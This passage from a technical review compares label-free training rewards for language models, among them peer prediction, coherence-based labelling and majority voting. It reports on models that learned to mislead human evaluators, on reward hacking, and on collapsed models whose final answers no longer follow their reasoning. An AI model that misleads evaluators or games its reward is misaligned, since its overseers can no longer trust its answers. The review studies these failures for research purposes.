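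A large expert could easily produce this pattern. On easy questions it can predict the target's answer without help, so the source can gain little. GRPO and DPO only compare answers to the same question, so the negative figure doesn't prove that a large expert would train models to give wrong answers, nor does the positive figure for the 0.5-billion-parameter expert prove that it would train them to give correct ones. Calculating the correlations separately for each question would show whether correct answers get higher rewards than wrong ones.

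### Mixed families and trained deception

If the participants are copies of one model, an honest answer might score well only because it resembles the answers of an honest majority. To rule this out, Qiu and colleagues used three honest and three deceptive participants, built from Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They again found that weaker experts were better at separating honest from deceptive answers.

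This removes the advantage of numbers and makes a shared house style a less likely explanation. It does not entirely rule out similarity, because honest answers from different families can resemble one another when there is one correct answer and many ways to be wrong. In the example at the start of this section, honest participants outscore an equal number of liars, even though the score counts only matches. The comparison with the consistency method is more informative. That method's best correlation with correctness was 0.151, compared with 0.195 for peer prediction. Peer prediction may therefore capture something beyond agreement, but the difference is small.

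Models instructed to lie may do so in an obvious way, so Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) introduced this model, whose reward was based on people's choices between chatbot answers. After the training, the rate at which human evaluators approved incorrect answers on a difficult reading test rose by 24.1%. Qiu and colleagues compared MisleadLM with Llama-2-7B, the model it came from, and saw a similar inverse-scaling trend.

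The origin of MisleadLM's behaviour is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task. In the reading task, the passages were cut so short that most questions could not be answered from them, so the model could learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. Carroll also co-wrote the peer-prediction paper.

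MisleadLM can still serve as a test case if its answers are misleading, whatever the cause. Success on it is weaker evidence that the score would detect deception arising from ordinary training. MisleadLM also learned to persuade people rather than to help an expert predict its peers, so detecting its misleading answers does not show that an expert would detect those of a model trained to exploit that expert.

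### Subjects in which the score works

The score tracks accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. The participants in this test were Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the expert was Mistral-7B. The larger models tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues calculated the correlation between average score and average accuracy.

| Subject group | Correlation |
|---|---|
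| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Qiu and colleagues report 123 domains in the science group and 132 in the other, although the dataset has only 85. The total, 255, is three times 85, so each data point is evidently one model's result in one domain. The figures for single subjects must therefore come from few independent observations. For instance, if biology consists of the three domains with that name, its correlation is based on nine points.

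The broad pattern is still plausible. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem share many intermediate steps, so one helps the expert to predict the other. Two paragraphs about history may share a correct fact but little else, so one may help less in predicting the other. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that models have more similar priors in scientific subjects, which would make those subjects come closer to meeting the conditions of their theorem.

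Average scores fell below zero in the lowest-scoring subjects, such as public relations and marketing. A correct expert could not produce this result, because mutual information is never negative. Reading the source's answer made Mistral's predictions worse on average in those subjects, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to Mistral there.

This limits where the method is useful. Developers need a substitute for an answer key more in subjects like the humanities, where the score is least informative, than in mathematics, where a program can already check the final answers to many problems. The method may still be useful for research-level mathematics and science, because their questions require reasoning but often have no known answers. None of these tests included such questions.

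### From ranking to optimisation

The reward is most likely to push a model towards truth when most of its peers are honest, the questions require reasoning, and the developer has checked the expert on similar material. It can push a model towards deception when half the pool is deceptive, as it did with Mistral, and there is little reason to expect it to make models accurate in general-knowledge subjects. Even where the reward initially favours truth, good results on fixed models may not hold once a model is trained on it.

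One reason is that the tests mostly compare very different answers. A model instructed to deceive differs from an honest one in almost everything it writes. During online training, a single model writes all the answers to a question, and if it is mostly honest, they may differ only in one step of reasoning or in their wording. A score that detects crude lies may miss these smaller differences, in which case style would determine which answer is reinforced.

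Tests on fixed models also give little information about rare answers, even those the expert greatly overrates. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a quirk that raises its score by 5 and has nothing to do with honesty. The quirk barely changes the win rates in a test. But if other answers score the same on average, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the odds of the quirk by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it appears in about 96 percent of answers. If the quirk is easier to produce in a false answer than in an honest one, honesty also declines.

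A developer could look for this problem before training by sampling many answers to each question from one model and keeping the highest-scoring one. Raising the number of samples per question from 1 to 256 gradually increases the optimisation pressure, up to a KL divergence of about 4.5 from the original model. If accuracy rises with the score at first but then falls as the score keeps rising, the expert is overrating some of the model's answers. The test needs an answer key and misses any trick that the model does not produce within 256 attempts, but it takes much less compute than a training run.

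## Training on agreement between models or samples

Very few training runs use a true peer-prediction score, and the main one, by Qiu and colleagues, applied little optimisation pressure. Chen and colleagues used such a score in an elicitation game but did not update the models' weights. Many more runs have trained models to agree with other models or with their own other answers. These signals lack some of the protections of peer prediction, but the runs show what long training without an answer key can do to a model.

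### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

The method closest to peer prediction comes from Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. Two of them, Shi Feng and Yiling Chen, also wrote *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*. Several models answer a question in random order, and each one reads the answers before its own. The last answer, $y_N$, serves as the group's aggregate answer. Every earlier model $i$, which wrote answer $y_i$ to question $x$, then receives the score

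$$r_i = \log p_i(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \log p_i(y_N \mid x)$$

This is a log-ratio score with the model's own answer as the source and the last answer as the target. The model also acts as its own expert, whereas Qiu and colleagues use a separate expert.

The larger difference lies in how the score affects training. Each model trains to make its own answer more likely, with a weight of

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r_i/3}}$$

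A score of −3 gives a weight of 0.73 and a score of 3 gives 0.27. The answers that help most to predict the aggregate therefore get the smallest updates, which is the reverse of what a peer-prediction reward would do. Feng, Zhang and colleagues reason that a model should change little if it already agrees with the group and should move towards the group if it disagrees. But the printed loss moves a model towards its own answer rather than the group's.

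If a model samples its answers from its current policy, training on them with a constant weight has no effect on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to one. Only variation in the weight has an average effect, which is the same as that of a policy gradient with $\alpha_i$ as the reward. Taken literally, the rule favours answers that help *less* to predict the aggregate.

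Accuracy still rose for all three models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on all three sets of mathematics problems. After five passes through the questions, the average gain was 3.0 points on SimulEq, 2.2 on MATH-500-Numeric and 4.3 on MultiArith. The nine individual gains ranged from 0.9 to 7.7 points, and two were smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The models trained on unlabelled questions from the same benchmarks they were tested on, and Feng, Zhang and colleagues leave testing on unseen questions to later work.

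The gains may have come from something other than the score. If the models sampled their training answers at a low temperature, which favours likely words, training on those answers would make them more consistent. The last model's update may also have contributed, because that model trains on an answer it wrote after reading its peers' work. If the update shows it only the question, it learns to reach that answer without seeing their work. The code may also differ from the printed rule.

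The published comparisons do not isolate the score's contribution. The method beat training on a model's own answers and fine-tuning on answers that agreed with a majority vote, but neither baseline keeps the sequence of peers and removes only the weights. Two further runs would isolate it, one with every weight set to 0.5 and one with the sign of $r_i$ reversed.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues also offer a convergence theorem, but its assumptions rule out failure. It represents each model's ability as a single number and assumes that both this number and the quality of the aggregate can only rise. The equations imply that every model eventually becomes perfect, provided at least one starts with some ability. In the experiments, the gains levelled off with the best model at 34 percent on MATH-500-Numeric.

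Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, keep a separate model in the expert's role but drop the source and the target. Their reward is the average log-probability that this second model assigns to the words of an answer. They argue that a model cannot game this reward through self-consistency, since the second model is independent. The model being trained could still raise its reward by writing predictable text, such as the same phrase repeated many times. The log-ratio score subtracts the expert's first forecast to avoid rewarding such predictability.

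### Internal Coherence Maximization

Agreement can also help to choose labels before any training starts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds coherent, then fine-tune the model on them. They call the method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Each example is a claim, such as "this solution is correct", and each label is true or false. The score for a set of labels $D$ is

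$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

where $D_{-i}$ is the set of all the other labelled examples and $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled true. The search starts from about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change if the score rises or falls only slightly.

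Unlike a peer-prediction score, the sum measures how well labels on *different* questions predict one another, and it subtracts nothing for labels that are predictable anyway. Labelling every claim "true" therefore scores very well. Suppose 1,000 claims form 500 pairs in which exactly one claim is true. If every label is correct and the model predicts each with probability 0.9, the sum is about −105. If every label is "true" and the model predicts each with probability 0.99, the sum is about −10. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$, which turns this difference into a lead of almost 4,800 points for the all-"true" labels. Their contradictions subtract only 1,000 points, even though the formula counts each pair twice. This helps explain why the search has to repair contradictions directly.

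With those repairs, the method worked well. The table compares the accuracy of models fine-tuned on ICM labels with that of models fine-tuned on reference labels.

| Task | Reference labels | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | answer key | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | answer key | 92.0% | 90.9% |
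| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | one human judgment each | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | answer key | 80.5% | 79.7% |

On the blog posts, human annotators reached only 60 percent. Wen and colleagues found their results suspiciously good, so they reran the experiment on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them replicated it with different code.

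Wen and colleagues found that models did substantially worse when prompted with labels containing random errors than with ICM's labels, even though both sets were equally accurate. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of what is correct, including its mistakes. This is some evidence that the method elicits what a model believes, though a coherent misconception would also score well. The meaning of the words also helps ICM tell true labels from flipped ones, which peer-prediction scores cannot do. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

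Wen and colleagues then used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained a reward model on them. They used reinforcement learning with this reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model scored the assistants, so people did not directly confirm the result. The assistant was trained online, but its reward model stayed fixed and did not depend on other copies' replies.

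ICM has two documented failures. It did no better than chance at learning to prefer poems that mention the sun, because nothing the model has learned about good poems favors mentioning it. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency requirement, the search almost always ended by giving every example the same label on Alpaca, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. Stability on one task is therefore weak evidence of stability on another.

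### Rewarding the majority answer

In the simplest agreement reward, one model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one receives a reward of 1. This is close to plain agreement between copies, because it subtracts nothing for agreement across questions. *TTRL* (2025) trains with this reward on the test questions themselves, without their correct answers. This raised the accuracy of a majority vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 problems of MATH-500 from 66.4 to 85.2 percent, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026).

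On a single question, such a reward can only reinforce the answer the model already tends to give. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model answers the circle puzzle with 3 in 60 percent of samples and with 4, the correct answer, in the rest, it learns to answer 3 every time, and its accuracy on that question falls from 40 percent to zero. Its answers no longer show its earlier doubt, though one could still call them truthful if the most common answer is what the model believes.

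This account cannot explain why training also corrects some answers on which the majority was wrong. Wilson and colleagues attribute these corrections to the weights that all questions share. In a typical batch, less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question, and the rest comes from the others. A wrong majority on one question therefore has little effect unless many wrong majorities push the weights in the same direction.

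In five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, researchers compared the training update from majority votes with the update from correct answers for each batch of mathematics problems. After correcting for the limited number of problems, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction within measurement error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them. However, the model trained on correct answers ended up performing better than the one trained on majority votes.

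The pattern of the errors mattered more than their number. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30 percent of the correct rewards at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. When they flipped the same share by a single rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer kept that direction. A frozen expert that scores bullet points too highly on every question would make this second kind of error.

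### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on mathematics tests even when trained with random rewards, which were unrelated to their answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

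In the basic policy-gradient formula, random rewards should have no effect on average, because when the reward is independent of the answer, the pushes towards and away from any answer cancel out. One explanation for the gains is clipping, a limit that GRPO and similar methods place on how far an update may shift a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a token with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Clipping can therefore favour common tokens and strengthen habits the model already has, such as working through a problem in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the outputs are.

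Memorisation is another explanation. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on spurious rewards makes the Qwen models retrieve stored answers. On a third view, clipping is too weak to explain the gains, and strong models outside the Qwen family improve as well. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

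*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the effect as a measuring tool. Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so any improvement must come from what the model already had. Early checkpoints barely improved with correct or random rewards. Later ones learned from correct rewards, and during a middle stage of training some runs also reached high accuracy with random rewards.

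A random-reward control is essential for testing peer prediction, because random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A 20-point gain from a peer-prediction score would therefore show very little about the score itself. A good control would shuffle the actual scores among the answers to each question, which keeps the size and spread of the rewards and removes only their connection to the answers. It should use the same questions, clipping and number of updates as the peer-prediction run. Researchers should run both on more than one model family and test on problems written after the models' training data were collected.

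The same doubt applies to the early gains from majority votes, many of which come from Qwen2.5-Math models. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority votes helped only such models in their main experiments. The measurements by Wilson and colleagues are stronger evidence that the votes carry information about correctness, because they include two Llama models and compare the direction of each update instead of the final accuracy.

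### How majority-vote training collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward for long enough to see the reward fail. They used three sets of mathematics problems, sampled 32 answers to each problem, and tested the model on other competitions. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. When trained on the two easier sets, it roughly matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on correct answers.

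On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply. At the same time, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. The collapsed model wrote essentially random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy, since identical answers always match the majority. Training on the easier MATH problems led to a similar collapse after more than two passes.

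Rahman and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 updates as the model converged on a single output. Llama-3.2-3B gained nothing from majority votes until it was further pretrained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned on worked reasoning. This suggests that the reward's effect depends heavily on the starting model.

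He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider comparison. They tested several rewards that a model computes from its own answers or confidence, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. When the decline began depended mainly on whether the starting model's confidence matched its correctness, and less on the training settings.

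A collapsed model can keep its ability to reason. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models trained on majority votes did about as well on coding and general-knowledge tests after the collapse as before it. The models had learned to give a wrong but consistent final answer, while the reasoning before it stayed largely orderly. This comes close to directly demonstrating untruthful reporting, since the final answer no longer depends on the model's reasoning. Shafayat and colleagues saw random text instead, so collapse may take more than one form.

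Several changes delay or prevent it:

- Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the starting model once and kept them as fixed labels. Training became stable and reached about the same accuracy. This matches the theory for a learner with fixed peers, because a constant answer earns nothing if the peers never adopt it.
- They also trained on the easiest third of the problems, and no collapse occurred in three passes. Stopping early works too, but it requires some problems with known answers.
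- *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) blocks updates to the tokens of the final answer, so that the model can raise its reward only by changing its reasoning. This beat ordinary majority voting by 4.24 points when the model trained on test questions.
- Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, who wrote *Co-rewarding*, blame the collapse on the reward's reliance on a single view of each question. A version of their method takes a second vote on a rephrased question.
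- He and colleagues found that very small training sets avoid collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest why. With only 30 problems, the model soon gives a stable answer to each, after which the reward no longer changes it.

Using several models is not automatically safer, because one model that has collapsed to a single answer can outvote two better ones. RLCCF (He et al.) weights each model's votes in proportion to the size of its largest group of matching answers. Suppose two models each give the correct answer in 5 of 8 samples and scatter the rest, while a third gives the same wrong answer 8 times. The correct answer gets 5 × 5 + 5 × 5 = 50 points and the wrong one gets 8 × 8 = 64, so the two better models would then train on the wrong answer.

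The table compares the main runs, with the peer-prediction run for reference.

| Run | Reward or training signal | Online or offline | Distinct models trained or voting | Outcome | Sign of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | log-ratio score from a separate expert | offline | 1 | regained 50 to 62% of lost accuracy | none reported; peers were fixed |
| Feng, Zhang and colleagues | own answers, with less weight for a higher log-ratio score | online | 3 | average gains of 2.2 to 4.3 points | none in five passes |
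| Wen and colleagues, fine-tuning | labels that predict one another without contradictions | offline | 1 | close to training on an answer key | one label for everything on Alpaca if contradictions are allowed |
| *TTRL*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | match with the majority | online | 1 | majority vote up from 66.4 to 85.2% | training described as stable |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | match with the majority | online | 1 | peak at 400 to 600 updates, then a sharp fall | same final answer to nearly every problem |
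| Shafayat and colleagues, fixed labels | match with the starting model's majority | online, with labels fixed in advance | 1 | similar accuracy to majority voting | training stayed stable |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B on science | match with the majority | online | 1 | brief gain | convergence on one output after 500 updates |
| Random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | unrelated to the answer | online | 1 | up 21.4 points on MATH-500 | none described |

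### Would the CA mechanism prevent this collapse?

The CA mechanism subtracts agreement across questions, but none of the majority-vote runs in the table does. This subtraction would remove the reward for the answer that the collapsed models settled on. Suppose a model answers 0 in 90 percent of samples, whatever the problem, and answers correctly in the other 10 percent. Under plain agreement, 0 gets a reward of 0.9 and the correct answer gets 0.1. Under the CA mechanism, 0 gets 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the correct answer still gets about 0.1 if the problems have different solutions. Training would therefore lead the model back towards correct answers even this late. Only a model that had collapsed completely would be stuck, because all its answers would get zero.

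If a developer kept the majority vote and subtracted a match with the majority on another question, 0 would earn 1 − 1 = 0 when it is the majority answer to both. The correct answer would match neither majority and also earn 0, so the reward would not move the model away from answering 0. The subtraction therefore has to use the share of matching answers. Even then, it would under-reward correct answers to hard problems when those answers are also common on other problems. If 2 is the final answer in 8 percent of all samples, a correct 2 that matches 10 percent of its peers earns only 0.02, less than an unusual wrong answer that matches 5 percent.

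Errors tied to a particular question would remain. If 70 percent of samples answer 3 to the circle puzzle and 20 percent answer 4, then 3 still earns a much higher reward than 4, because few other problems have that answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this kind of error from chance errors caused by small samples. More samples or more cautious updates can reduce the effect of chance, but identifying a majority that is wrong in the whole population of answers generally requires outside information.

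The subtraction also wouldn't penalize a rule that gives different answers to different questions, like the word-count rule in the binary example. A model that always answered with the last number in the problem would earn a CA score close to 1, while an honest model whose answers match 60 percent of the time would earn about 0.6. A constant answer is probably the easiest shortcut for a model to learn, which may be why the published runs ended in constant answers. Blocking that shortcut could lead the model to learn the next easiest one.

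The analysis by Wilson and colleagues indicates how much harm such a shared rule can do. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of questions with a wrong reward, and suppose these errors are as large as the correct updates. As the batch grows, the part of the update that points in a wrong direction, relative to the correct update, approaches

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

where $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors on different questions align and $\rho_g$ does the same for the correct updates. Unrelated misconceptions have a $\rho_e$ near zero, so their effects on other questions cancel out, although the model may still learn each wrong answer if it sees the same question often enough. If the errors are as closely aligned as the correct updates and affect 30 percent of the questions, the misdirected part stays at 0.3 however large the batch.

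Repeating the DAPO run with the CA subtraction would test this directly. The original run collapsed within about a thousand updates, so the new one would not need to be unusually long. The comparison should measure accuracy, how often the final answer follows from the model's reasoning, and how often it merely repeats a number from the question.
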